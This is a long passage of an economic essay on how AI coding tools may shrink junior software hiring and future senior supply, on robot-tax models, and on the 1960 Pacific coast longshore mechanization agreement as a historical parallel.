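Another argument that mass replacement would defeat itself is that senior engineers learn much of what they know by working as juniors. A firm that gives junior work to AI saves money now and can still hire seniors whom other firms trained. If most firms do the same, too few people will learn the job, and years later all firms will struggle to find engineers who can decide what to build and check what AI has written.

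### Why a firm can't recover the cost of training

Suppose a company spends $60,000 worth of its senior engineers' time training a junior, who is then worth $150,000 a year to any employer. If the company offers $130,000 to recover its costs, a rival that spent nothing on training can offer $149,000. The company has to match that or lose the engineer, who gets the return on the training either way. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms therefore invest too little in general skills, which are useful to other employers. The problem is smaller for knowledge of one bank's old payment system, which is worth little to anyone else.

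Employers have usually recovered the cost of training junior staff while training them. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews. The lawyer accepts lower pay in return for learning, and the firm makes its money back before the lawyer can leave.

AI upsets this bargain by making routine work cheap. If a junior engineer's routine work is worth $90,000 a year and teaching them costs $30,000, the employer breaks even at a salary of $60,000. If AI can do the same work for $10,000, the junior would have to pay the employer $20,000 a year for the employer to break even.

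### When simple work no longer pays for training

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models one expert training one junior in exchange for work. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The expert therefore stretches out the training to get more work from the junior, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

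In the model in *Training in the Age of AI*, AI has two opposing effects. It raises the floor, the output a junior must exceed to be worth more than AI. It also raises the ceiling, the output a fully trained person can produce with AI's help. If the ceiling is more than e (about 2.718) times the floor, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that ratio, the expert has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it. The paper's 2025 version measured the floor by what AI produces alone, while the current version uses the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat AI.

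A simplified calculation gives the same threshold. Let C be a trained person's yearly output, r the rate at which both sides discount the future, and T the length of training in years, during which the junior works for nothing. A junior with s years left will leave if they could already earn more elsewhere than the promise of finishing is worth. The expert can therefore teach only enough to raise the junior's yearly output to:

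C × e^(−rs)

Discounted back to the start, each year of the junior's work is worth C × e^(−rT), so all the training years together are worth:

T × C × e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The junior's output at the start is then C/e, or 37 percent of the ceiling, because the expert does best to teach that much straight away. If AI can only do work below that level, it takes nothing from the expert. If the floor is higher, training has to start at the floor and takes less time. With a discount rate of 10 percent and an unchanged ceiling, the results are:

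| Ceiling divided by floor | Length of training | Value to the expert, compared with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 10 years | 100% |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 94% |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years | 73% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | 41% |

The expert therefore loses little by falling slightly below the threshold, and a higher ceiling can make up for the loss. At a ratio of 2, a 50 percent rise in the ceiling would make training worth about 40 percent more. But if AI alone produces nearly as much as a trained person using it, the value of training may no longer cover the cost of hiring someone and getting them started.

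This explains why one firm might stop hiring juniors, but not why firms as a group would train too few. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model contains no externality, so the decision to end training harms no third party.

### Losses that a single firm ignores

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Novices pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill that can't be fully written down, by working beside an expert, and they become as skilled as that expert. The best experts spread their skill by taking on several novices each. Novices can't borrow against their future earnings, because a lender can't seize knowledge, and their wages can't fall below zero, so they can offer a good mentor only their work.

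When machines do more of the routine work, output rises immediately. But the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices move to weaker mentors and learn less. The next generation is less skilled than it would have been, which slows growth, and the long-run loss can exceed the initial gain. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, in which case it would not show up in counts of junior hiring.

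AI can also increase the number of juniors who learn from a leading engineer. Suppose the engineer runs one project with four juniors, and AI halves the number each project needs. If the engineer can now run three projects, the engineer mentors six juniors instead of four. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of places with good mentors better than this kind of expansion.

Two of Ide's assumptions don't fit software perfectly. Leading software companies pay juniors far more than zero, so they could cut starting salaries a long way before reaching his limit. Tacit knowledge may also be getting easier to share. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri and Houck, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and found that they were turning unwritten knowledge into written instructions and standards for AI, which juniors could also read.

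In a model by Afrouzi and colleagues, people learn by doing tasks, and what they learn is useful throughout their industry. Each firm alone has little effect on how fast the industry's workers learn, so it ignores that effect when it automates. If people can learn a lot on the job, the economy can settle into either of two long-run states. In one, experienced people use AI to create new kinds of work, which beginners learn from. In the other, AI does most or all of the beginners' tasks and few people gain experience. Cheaper AI improves the first state and worsens the second.

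In this model, workers are worse off in the second state, but firms' profits are about the same in both. Nearly all of the loss falls on workers, as in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, so firms that replace juniors have little reason of their own to prevent it.

### How many experienced engineers would be missing

A simple calculation shows the possible size and timing of a shortage. If 100,000 people start work as software engineers each year, 5 percent of those in the profession leave each year, and everyone who remains retires after 40 years, the profession will have about 1.74 million people. That is close to the number of software developers in the US. About 940,000 of them will have at least ten years' experience.

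Now suppose that employers hire only 50,000 beginners a year for five years and then return to 100,000. Assume also that nobody enters the profession later in life and that the rate of leaving doesn't change.

| Year after the cut begins | Engineers with at least ten years' experience who are missing | Share of the normal number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 13 | 85,000 | 9% |
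| 15 | 135,000 | 14% |
| 25 | 81,000 | 9% |

Employers see no shortage of experienced engineers for ten years after junior hiring falls, and the shortage peaks a decade after normal hiring resumes. If employers hired half the usual number of juniors for fifteen years, they would have 34 percent fewer experienced engineers in year 25 than with normal hiring.

The halving is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much AI has reduced the number of beginners entering the profession as a whole. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* reports a fall of about 40 percent, but only at some of the firms that adopted Copilot.

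### Whether people learn less when they work with AI

The shortage would be worse if the juniors firms still hire learned less because AI did their practice for them. In the Anthropic trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), participants who learned a new programming library with an AI chat assistant did worse on a quiz afterwards than those without one. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the trial is weaker evidence about juniors than press accounts suggested. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

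Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 first-year students on three short programming tasks. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the tasks, and those who could only search the web scored 69 percent. Two days later, on questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 39 percent and the web search group 52 percent. Some of these questions concerned details of the code they had submitted, so the result doesn't prove that the ChatGPT group had become worse programmers.

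Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but understood it much less well. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting with more accurate code. Weaker programmers with the agent submitted code as accurate as stronger ones did, so an employer who judged juniors by their finished code couldn't tell who had learned.

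These experiments lasted a few days at most. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with rating gains about 6 percent smaller. Among people who had qualified for contests that ban AI, there was no clear link. They may have used AI to support their practice rather than replace it, but the data can't establish this.

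Optimists reply that AI can teach juniors faster, and some experiments support them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews studies of how using AI affects what people can later do without it, with results ranging from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. In one trial with 211 people, those given access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations. In a trial with about 1,000 school mathematics students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 percent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss.

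Employers could set up AI to teach juniors, although deadlines give juniors a reason to let it do the work instead. Among Choudhuri and Houck's respondents, 37 percent said they had used AI to do work they couldn't do before. But this is self-reported, and doing a task with AI doesn't show that a person could do it, or check the result, without AI.

### What juniors and seniors report

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed eight juniors and six senior engineers in South Korea in March 2026. The juniors were students or recent graduates who had not yet started their careers. Several seniors said they now used AI for work they would once have given to juniors. One start-up founder had let many juniors go and reported "no impact whatsoever". All eight juniors said AI got them good results at university without the struggle they used to go through. One had tried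 to do without it until classmates' near-perfect scores made that too great a disadvantage.

There were exceptions. An engineer at a large company said juniors there did much the same work as before. Another described a team that has each newcomer take a tiny change, such as adding a missing full stop, through the whole release process, then gives them larger problems to solve without instructions. Companies can evidently still develop beginners if they plan how to do it.

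*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, all of whom had jobs. Most used AI for work they could check and avoided it where they couldn't. Twelve said they had stopped asking seniors how to write code and now asked about business rules and design, which could help them learn the parts of the job that AI does less well. But most also thought they were learning less deeply. Nearly all said AI made people dependent, though nearly all also denied being dependent themselves.

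The two studies cover 27 people in total, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, so they can show that these things happen in some places but not how often. Neither followed anyone over time, so they can't show whether today's juniors will become weaker seniors. The Brazilian study also leaves out people whom employers turned away. The founder's experience is weak evidence against the training argument, because a firm that stops hiring juniors should expect no immediate harm.

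### What could prevent the shortage

If experienced engineers become scarce, their pay should rise. Higher pay would attract people to the profession and might persuade juniors to accept lower starting pay. But the trained engineer receives the higher pay, and rivals have more reason to poach, so a firm still can't recover the cost of training unless it can keep the people it trains or share the cost through a levy or subsidy. The response would also be slow, because a beginner hired when the shortage appears in year 11 reaches ten years' experience in year 21. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a model by Friebel and colleagues in which firms alternate between employing many juniors and few.

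Higher pay could work faster by keeping experienced engineers in the profession. If, starting in year 10, a pay rise cut their departures from 5 to 3 percent a year, about 80,000 more would still be working in year 15, enough to cover more than half of the shortfall in the example.

AI may also do senior work before the shortage arrives. If demand for senior work stayed the same, the 14 percent shortfall would disappear once each remaining senior produced 17 percent more. That increase would be easy to reach over fifteen years, given that the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026.

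*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a larger change, in which expertise that only seniors had is codified and juniors can take over the work. Under some conditions, demand for juniors falls and then rises again, while demand for seniors keeps falling. For example, if the amount of work is fixed and seniors start out doing half of it and don't get any faster, a firm needs half as many of them once three-quarters of the work is codified, because only a quarter is left for them to do.

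Firms that stop training juniors are in effect betting that AI will learn to replace experienced judgement. If AI stalls before then, they will need about ten years to rebuild their supply of senior engineers. If it doesn't stall, there may be no shortage, but only because AI will have displaced senior engineers too.

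## When economic models favour slower automation

A new technology can make a country richer in the long run and still arrive too fast for the people whose work it automates. Economists have modelled when slowing it down would leave people better off overall. In four of these models, the best policy includes a small, usually temporary tax on automation. All four concern robots or the automation of routine jobs, so their relevance to software engineers depends on how well their assumptions fit engineers' situation.

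### Why a good technology can arrive too fast

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) starts from the fact that people take years to leave a declining occupation. In its model, machines that do the same work as people become steadily cheaper, and pay in the affected jobs falls until a person costs no more than a machine. Pay elsewhere rises because the economy has become more productive. Displaced workers share in that gain only after they change occupations.

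To estimate how quickly workers leave declining jobs, Lehr and Restrepo used data on Americans who held routine clerical, sales, factory and transport jobs in 1985. By 2007 their incomes had grown 16 percent less than those of similar workers in other jobs. The model reproduces this gap if about 2.7 percent of the affected workers move to other work each year. At that rate, and ignoring retirement, 76 percent would still be in those jobs after ten years and 58 percent after twenty.

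A tax on the machines raises the pay of everyone still competing with them. To find the best rate, Lehr and Restrepo add up the following product for every occupation:

(W / M) × (V − 1) × E

W is the total pay of workers in the occupation, and M is what firms spend on the machines. V is the value of an extra dollar to those workers, compared with its average value to everyone. E is the percentage by which their pay falls when firms use 1 percent more machines. Suppose W is twice M, an extra dollar is worth 20 percent more to these workers than to the average person, and E is 0.2. The occupation then adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, to the tax rate. As workers leave the occupation and firms spend more on machines, W/M shrinks and the tax falls towards zero.

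A small tax on machines does little damage. A 5 percent tax stops firms from using a machine only where it is less than 5 percent cheaper than the alternative, so society loses under 5 cents for each dollar that firms would have spent on the machine. Slower invention does more damage, because machines then cost more in every use and the government collects no revenue to share out. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had improved at half the speed, the loss would have been as bad as a 0.42 percent cut in everyone's consumption. Their results therefore support slowing the use of a technology, but not its development.

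A different argument for slowing automation applies even if the government does not care about inequality. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models displaced workers whose income drops at once and partly recovers after they find a new occupation. The timing of the drop would matter little if they could borrow against their later income, but many can't, so they badly need money in the years when automation lowers their pay.

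Firms do not take this into account. Suppose a displaced worker can spend $40,000 this year and expects to spend $60,000 in five years. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person spends, as Beraja and Zorzi assume, a dollar now is worth 1.5 times as much to the worker as a dollar in five years. At the model's interest rate of 2 percent, a firm treats it as worth only 1.1 times as much. The firm therefore gives too little weight to income lost early in the transition and automates too fast.

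In their simulation of the US economy from 1980, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax and 22 years under the best policy. That policy raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by 0.80 percent, but lowers it by 0.19 percent for other workers and 0.08 percent for later generations. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, compared with 4 percent in their 2022 working paper, so the size of the benefit is sensitive to modelling choices.

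In both models, the government would have no reason to tax machines if it could identify displaced workers and pay them enough directly. That has proved difficult. The US has a programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rise by less than one cent for each dollar of income lost to trade. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that displaced workers would need payments averaging about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total, to benefit as much as they would from the tax in their model.

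### Why the tax should end

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, assume that people choose between routine and non-routine skills before they start work and can't change afterwards. The government can see what people earn but not which skills they have. If it supports low earners generously, some people with non-routine skills may work fewer hours and claim the support too. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which reduces this incentive and lets the government redistribute more.

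The tax is justified only as help for people who chose their skills before robots became cheap. Generous support for routine workers would encourage young people, who can still choose, to learn skills that are losing value. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero because the older generations have retired. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent in welfare, and non-routine workers already in the labour force lose about as much.

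The faster robots improve, the sooner the tax on them should be phased out. If robot prices fell as quickly as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the best tax would be 5.7 percent in the first decade and 0.2 percent in the second. By then robots would be so cheap, and routine workers would work so few hours, that using the tax to support their pay would cost a lot and help them little.

Governments may find it hard to keep a promise to end the tax. Some young people will choose routine skills anyway, and a later government will want to help them by taxing robots again. If young people expect this, fewer will learn the new skills. Lehr and Restrepo also find that the tax should end sooner when it makes people slower to leave declining jobs. In some of these cases, a subsidy for automation should follow.

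Reformers may also fear that a slow change will never be completed. Colombia's government planned to lower import tariffs gradually from 1990 but made most of the cuts within two years, partly because it feared that opponents would block a slower reform. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a quarter of the original protection should have remained ten years later. They estimate that 3 percent of workers in the protected industries moved each year, while the rapid cut would have been right only if about 20 percent had.

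### How large a tax inequality can justify

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) also assumes that the income tax can't distinguish between people with different skills. But its model has only one period, so it can't show when a tax should end. The model's advantage is that it needs few assumptions about how robots and people work together. It mainly requires evidence of how a technology changes pay at each level of the wage distribution.

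In their April 2022 draft, they use evidence on industrial robots in the US to estimate that the best robot tax is between 3.8 and 6.4 percent, with a central estimate of 4.3 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the range in the published article is 1 to 3.7 percent. Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

The justified tax rate depends on how much a technology changes relative pay per dollar firms spend on it. In the 2022 draft, Chinese imports affected relative pay about as much as robots did. But total US earnings were 245 times spending on robots and 26 times spending on Chinese imports, so the justified tariff was only 0.07 percent. By the same reasoning, if firms spend far more on AI than they did on robots, AI would have to affect inequality much more than robots did to justify a similar tax.

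| Model | What justifies the tax | Best tax rate | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers take years to move | 7.5–10% in the first decade | Fades over the following decades |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | 5%, rising to nearly 7% | About year 25 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older workers can't change their skills | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | After three decades |
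| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen pay gaps | 3.8–6.4% in the 2022 draft, 1–3.7% as published | No end date in the model |

The three models that follow people over time all favour a temporary tax because some workers chose their skills before the change and need time to adjust or retire. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* has a different purpose, which is to make firms pay for the customers they cause one another to lose.

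### How turnover sets a natural pace

A firm can also shrink gradually by not replacing people who leave. Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers hires nobody and loses 10 percent of its remaining engineers each year. It will have 900 after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three, a reduction of 27 percent without layoffs.

The whole profession can't shrink that fast through departures alone, because many engineers who leave one software company join another. According to the official projections, roughly 4.5 percent of engineers leave the occupation each year, so the profession would shrink by 13 percent in three years if nobody entered it. If every firm stopped hiring at once, resignations would probably fall, since engineers would have fewer jobs to move to.

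Turnover therefore limits how fast productivity can rise before employers have more engineers than they need. If output per engineer grows by a share g each year, the amount of software work grows by d and a share q of engineers leave, employers can avoid layoffs as long as:

1 + g ≤ (1 + d) / (1 − q)

If 4.5 percent of engineers leave each year and the amount of work does not grow, output per engineer can rise by at most 4.7 percent a year. If the work grows by 5 percent a year, the limit is 9.9 percent.

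At that limit employers hire nobody, so young applicants bear the whole cost. In the example of the firm with 1,000 engineers, the firm would normally have hired 300 people over the three years to replace those who left. The table compares the hiring freeze with a slower route to the same final size:

| | Hires in years 1–3 | Hires in years 4–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze for three years, then replace everyone who leaves | 0 | 219 | 219 |
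| Spread the same reduction evenly over six years | 139 | 118 | 257 |

Taking twice as long to automate creates only 38 more openings over six years. The main benefit is that people who graduate in the first three years still have some jobs to apply for.

### What delay costs

While firms wait, customers pay more for software and go without some of the programs that AI would have made worth building. If AI could save a country's businesses $10 billion a year, each year of delay costs them that much. All four models count this lost output, which is one reason their taxes are small. In an earlier version of their paper, Costinot and Werning showed that better technology is always welcome in their framework, even when the government has few ways to share the gains.

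A ban costs more than a tax because it also blocks the uses that would save the most. Lehr and Restrepo find one case for a complete delay. If workers can save, the best policy is to hold automation back for about five years, so that people have time to build up savings and change jobs. The delay costs little only at the very beginning, when firms would spend little on the machines anyway. Software firms are past that stage, since most professional developers already use coding agents every week.

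Delay could also slow improvements in the technology. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the pace of adoption doesn't affect technological progress, and they acknowledge that this leaves out what firms learn from one another by using a new technology. If such learning is important, the government may need to subsidise early use, which would offset some or all of the tax.

None of the four robot-tax calculations includes foreign rivals that keep automating while domestic firms hold back. This matters for software, which customers can easily buy from abroad. A modest tax would do limited harm. If AI makes up 20 percent of a project's cost, a 7 percent tax on AI raises the total by 1.4 percent. A ban could leave domestic firms with much higher costs than their foreign rivals, and they might then lose the jobs it was meant to protect.

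Slower change can also protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those who don't. Beraja and Zorzi account for this and find that later generations lose slightly under their policy. Rebelo and colleagues account for it in another way, by including how support for old skills affects what young people choose to learn.

The right pace is also hard to know in advance, and the models don't account for this. Lehr and Restrepo had decades of wage data, yet their best starting tax ranges from 7 to 16 percent depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risks. A government managing coding agents would have to set a rate while the tools were still improving quickly. It would also have to decide what to tax, and Beraja and Zorzi warn that AI which displaces workers may be harder to identify than technology such as automated checkouts. They suggest governments could start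 by temporarily reducing existing subsidies for automation, since many tax codes favour investment in equipment and software.

### Do software engineers meet the conditions?

The borrowing argument is weak for experienced engineers, most of whom earn enough to save. Beraja and Zorzi themselves note that AI that works with language tends to affect skilled, higher-paid people who can borrow more easily. The argument fits recent graduates better because they have had little time to save.

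Engineers' high pay also weakens the argument from inequality. Costinot and Werning's tax is positive because robots widen pay gaps. If AI mainly lowered the pay of well-paid programmers, the same formula could produce a subsidy instead. Lehr and Restrepo similarly find a stronger case for a tax when the displaced workers were already poorer than others.

It is less clear how easily engineers could move to other work. Many of their skills are transferable, and someone who understands a bank's payment systems could manage products or oversee compliance. If 20 percent of displaced engineers moved to other occupations each year, there would be little reason to slow the change for their sake. But the models assume that some occupations are unaffected and offer rising pay, and AI is changing many of the office jobs that engineers would move into. Beraja and Zorzi also find that a tax has larger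 benefits when the pay gap opens faster than it did for routine workers, so the speed of the change strengthens the case for one.

The models fit worst for people entering the profession, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Lehr and Restrepo assume that each new generation starts work in an unaffected occupation. In the other two models that follow people over time, young people choose their occupation or skills freely before they start work. Rebelo and colleagues describe past changes as slow enough for older workers to keep their jobs while their children adapted. In US software, older workers have largely kept their jobs, but the number of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by more than a fifth since late 2022.

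Someone who began a computer science degree in 2021 chose their skills before the shock, as a 50-year-old programmer did, but may have no job to protect. Severance pay and limits on layoffs don't help someone who has yet to find a job, and they may make employers more cautious about hiring.

A model by Asriyan (2026) comes closer to this situation. When machines take over junior work, people in careers that depend on experience earn less at the start and more later. People choosing a career give less weight to later earnings, so fewer enter and experienced workers become scarce. Workers who are already experienced receive the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevents the harm therefore makes some workers worse off, and senior engineers might have reason to oppose measures that bring more juniors into the profession.

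A tax of the size these models support would also do little for junior hiring where AI is already far cheaper than a person. In the earlier training example, AI did a junior's routine work, once worth $90,000 a year, for $10,000. A 7 percent tax would raise the cost to $10,700.

Direct payments look more practical for software than for the economy as a whole, because the profession is small. Beraja and Zorzi's figure of about $19,000 per displaced worker would come to roughly $32 billion even if all 1.7 million US software developers qualified, compared with $1.1 trillion for the workers in their model. But it is much easier for officials to identify a laid-off engineer than a graduate who would have found a job if AI had not existed.

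## Earlier transitions: docks, telephone exchanges, printing and factories

Negotiation, like a tax, can control how fast automation proceeds. In some earlier transitions, employers and unions negotiated the pace and terms. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021), a history of New York's blue-collar unions after the Second World War, concludes that the unions had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for future generations. Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast made the best-documented bargain of this kind, with much the same result.

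### How Pacific dockworkers came to accept machines

Before shipping containers, longshoremen, the dockworkers who load and unload ships, moved cargo by the sack, crate and barrel. On the Pacific coast they belonged to the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, led by Harry Bridges. After a bitter strike in 1934, the union built up rules that limited how hard its members worked. A sling load, the amount a crane lifted at one time, could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men worked each hatch, and often four rested while the other four handled cargo. When goods arrived on a pallet, longshoremen had to unload them onto the pier and stack them on another pallet before loading them onto the ship.

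Shipping companies wanted to end these rules. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union was worried because high labour costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and trains. It expected new methods to come whether it agreed or not. In 1957 its leaders decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in the old rules.

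The two sides first tried the idea on a small scale in a 1959 contract. Employers paid $1.5 million into a fund and could bring in labour-saving devices, but they could not yet reduce the size of work gangs. They agreed to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from normal departures, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

### What each side gave up in 1960

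On 18 October 1960 the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented all the large shipping and cargo-handling firms on the coast. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labour-saving devices and direct the work, and they no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". The minimum number of men in a ship's hold fell to four, with two more for unloading by hand and four more for loading.

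If the two sides disagreed about staffing for a new method, the employer could set the staffing level until the grievance procedure settled the matter. Longshoremen had to keep working in the meantime unless they faced a genuine danger to health or safety. The agreement banned "speed up" but defined it as an onerous workload for an individual, so the union couldn't object just because a gang moved more cargo. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, roughly their daily contribution.

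In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with the $1.5 million from 1959, that made $29 million. According to Keesling, $3 million a year was for retirement and death benefits and $2 million was for guaranteeing earnings. A longshoreman with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, on top of his pension, or take the money in monthly instalments from 62. If new methods left too little work, the fund would raise a longshoreman's pay to the equivalent of 35 hours' work a week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records that the settlement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation.

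The guarantee did not apply if work fell because trade was slow. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. Employers therefore knew their maximum cost, and longshoremen bore the risk that the fund would not cover their full benefits.

The annual $5 million equalled about 5 percent of what employers spent on longshore labour in 1960. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, puts the industry's savings over the life of the contract at about $200 million, and Keesling cites an estimated net gain of $120 million. Keesling's own data suggest a similar amount, since at 1960 productivity the cargo handled from 1961 to mid-1966 would have cost about $130 million more in labour. On these figures, the fund gave longshoremen roughly 15 to 22 percent of the savings, though they also won pay rises in those years.

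### Who was left out

The agreement covered "all present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, except those who left. It excluded people who joined later, the "B men" (a permanent second tier of workers without full registration), and casual workers hired by the day.

*B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) describes the B men's position from the viewpoint of a fierce opponent of Bridges. B men paid union dues but could not vote, and in San Francisco they had to sit in a separate part of the balcony at union meetings. Full members chose their jobs first, leaving B men the heaviest and dirtiest work. By Weir's account, the older members who could benefit from the fund handled little more than half the cargo that financed it. In 1963 the union and employers expelled 82 B men, more than four-fifths of them Black, from the docks after secret hearings.

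Weir also says that employers could now exceed the 2,100-pound limit even for cargo that men moved by hand. The agreement was slightly less harsh than that, because it kept the limit where longshoremen worked exactly as before. But adding men to a gang counted as a change of method, so an employer could raise the load by adding a few. Weir cites a union bulletin reporting that the accident rate rose by 20 percent in the first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. One year's figures could be a coincidence, but they are consistent with longshoremen's complaints about heavier loads.

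Employers could raise output more cheaply by giving longshoremen more to lift than by buying machines, so by 1963 the union was demanding faster mechanisation. In 1965 an arbitrator ordered employers to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). An agreement that lets employers change methods doesn't ensure that they will make the work easier.

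Many full members were unhappy too. More than a third voted against the 1960 agreement, according to Carlsson. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and writer, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions that an earlier one had handed down.

### Why $13 million was left over

Keesling's figures show how output and work changed. General cargo counts at its full weight, and bulk cargo, such as grain, at a fifth of its weight. The dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

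| Year | Tons handled per hour (1960 = 100) | Hours worked (millions) | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 24 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1965 | 131 | 24 | $5.31 | $4.85 |
| 1970 | 240 | 20 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 561 | 12 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

By 1965 longshoremen handled 31 percent more cargo per hour than in 1960, but they worked slightly more hours in total because the amount of cargo had grown by 34 percent. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, so the fund never had to make up anyone's pay. When the contract ended in 1966, about $13 million was left in it.

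The union voted to divide the money, and 8,726 longshoremen received $1,223 each, a total of $10.7 million. Fully registered clerks were also entitled to benefits from the fund, and their payments probably account for the rest.

The earnings guarantee was therefore never tested under the first contract. Rising trade, including military cargo for the Vietnam War, did more than the fund to keep longshoremen in work. The retirement payments were more important because they encouraged older men to leave.

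The later fall in numbers was gradual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16,428 longshoremen, clerks and foremen in the union on the Pacific coast in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975, a fall of 31 percent, or about 2 percent a year. The two sides achieved this mainly by restricting recruitment. Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, wrote in 1979 that nobody had been laid off. He had taken part in the negotiations, but the slow decline makes his statement plausible.

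Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered longshoremen fell by 10 percent on the Pacific coast and 35 percent on the East and Gulf coasts, where a different union resisted automation, according to Fairley's figures in Air Freight News. Cooperation may have helped the Pacific ports attract cargo. But booming trade with Asia would have favoured them anyway, so the whole difference can't be due to the agreement.

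### Containers and the strike of 1971

The union gave up the earnings guarantee just before its members needed it. A new five-year contract in 1966 raised the employers' contribution to $6.9 million a year and the retirement payment to $13,000, but it no longer guaranteed anyone a job or a minimum number of hours. Weir reports that 42 percent of full members voted against the contract, and members in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle rejected it.

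Container traffic on the Pacific coast grew from about 0.5 million tons in 1960 to 8.7 million in 1970. Hours of longshore work fell by about a fifth between 1969 and 1970. Containers also let warehouse workers far from the ships, many of them members of the Teamsters union, pack and unpack cargo that longshoremen had handled on the pier.

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coast-wide strike in 23 years. They wanted a guaranteed full week's work or pay, and control of container packing. They also objected to "steady men", skilled crane and machine operators who worked for one company instead of taking jobs in turn from the union's hiring hall. A court order interrupted the strike, which closed the ports for 134 days in all. The employers estimated that longshoremen lost $45 million in wages and benefits in the first 100 days, more than the entire fund of 1960.

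The settlement of February 1972 guaranteed fully registered workers 36 hours' pay a week. For the first time, the guarantee also covered B men, who were promised 18 hours. Employers agreed to pay up to $5.2 million a year towards the guarantee, and a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. A federal judge struck down the tax that May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974). In 1973 the employers also promised not to shrink the registered workforce except through normal departures.

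These guarantees didn't settle who would do work that did not exist in 1960. Computers took over planning ships' loads and tracking cargo, and employers could move such tasks to offices inland. In *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, Levinson (2012) connects a series of later disputes to this gap, including a 2012 strike in which a few hundred clerks disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day. An earlier six-year contract had guaranteed clerks work on the docks until they retired, but the union apparently did not win back the planning of ships' loads, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win*.

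### New York's longer guarantee

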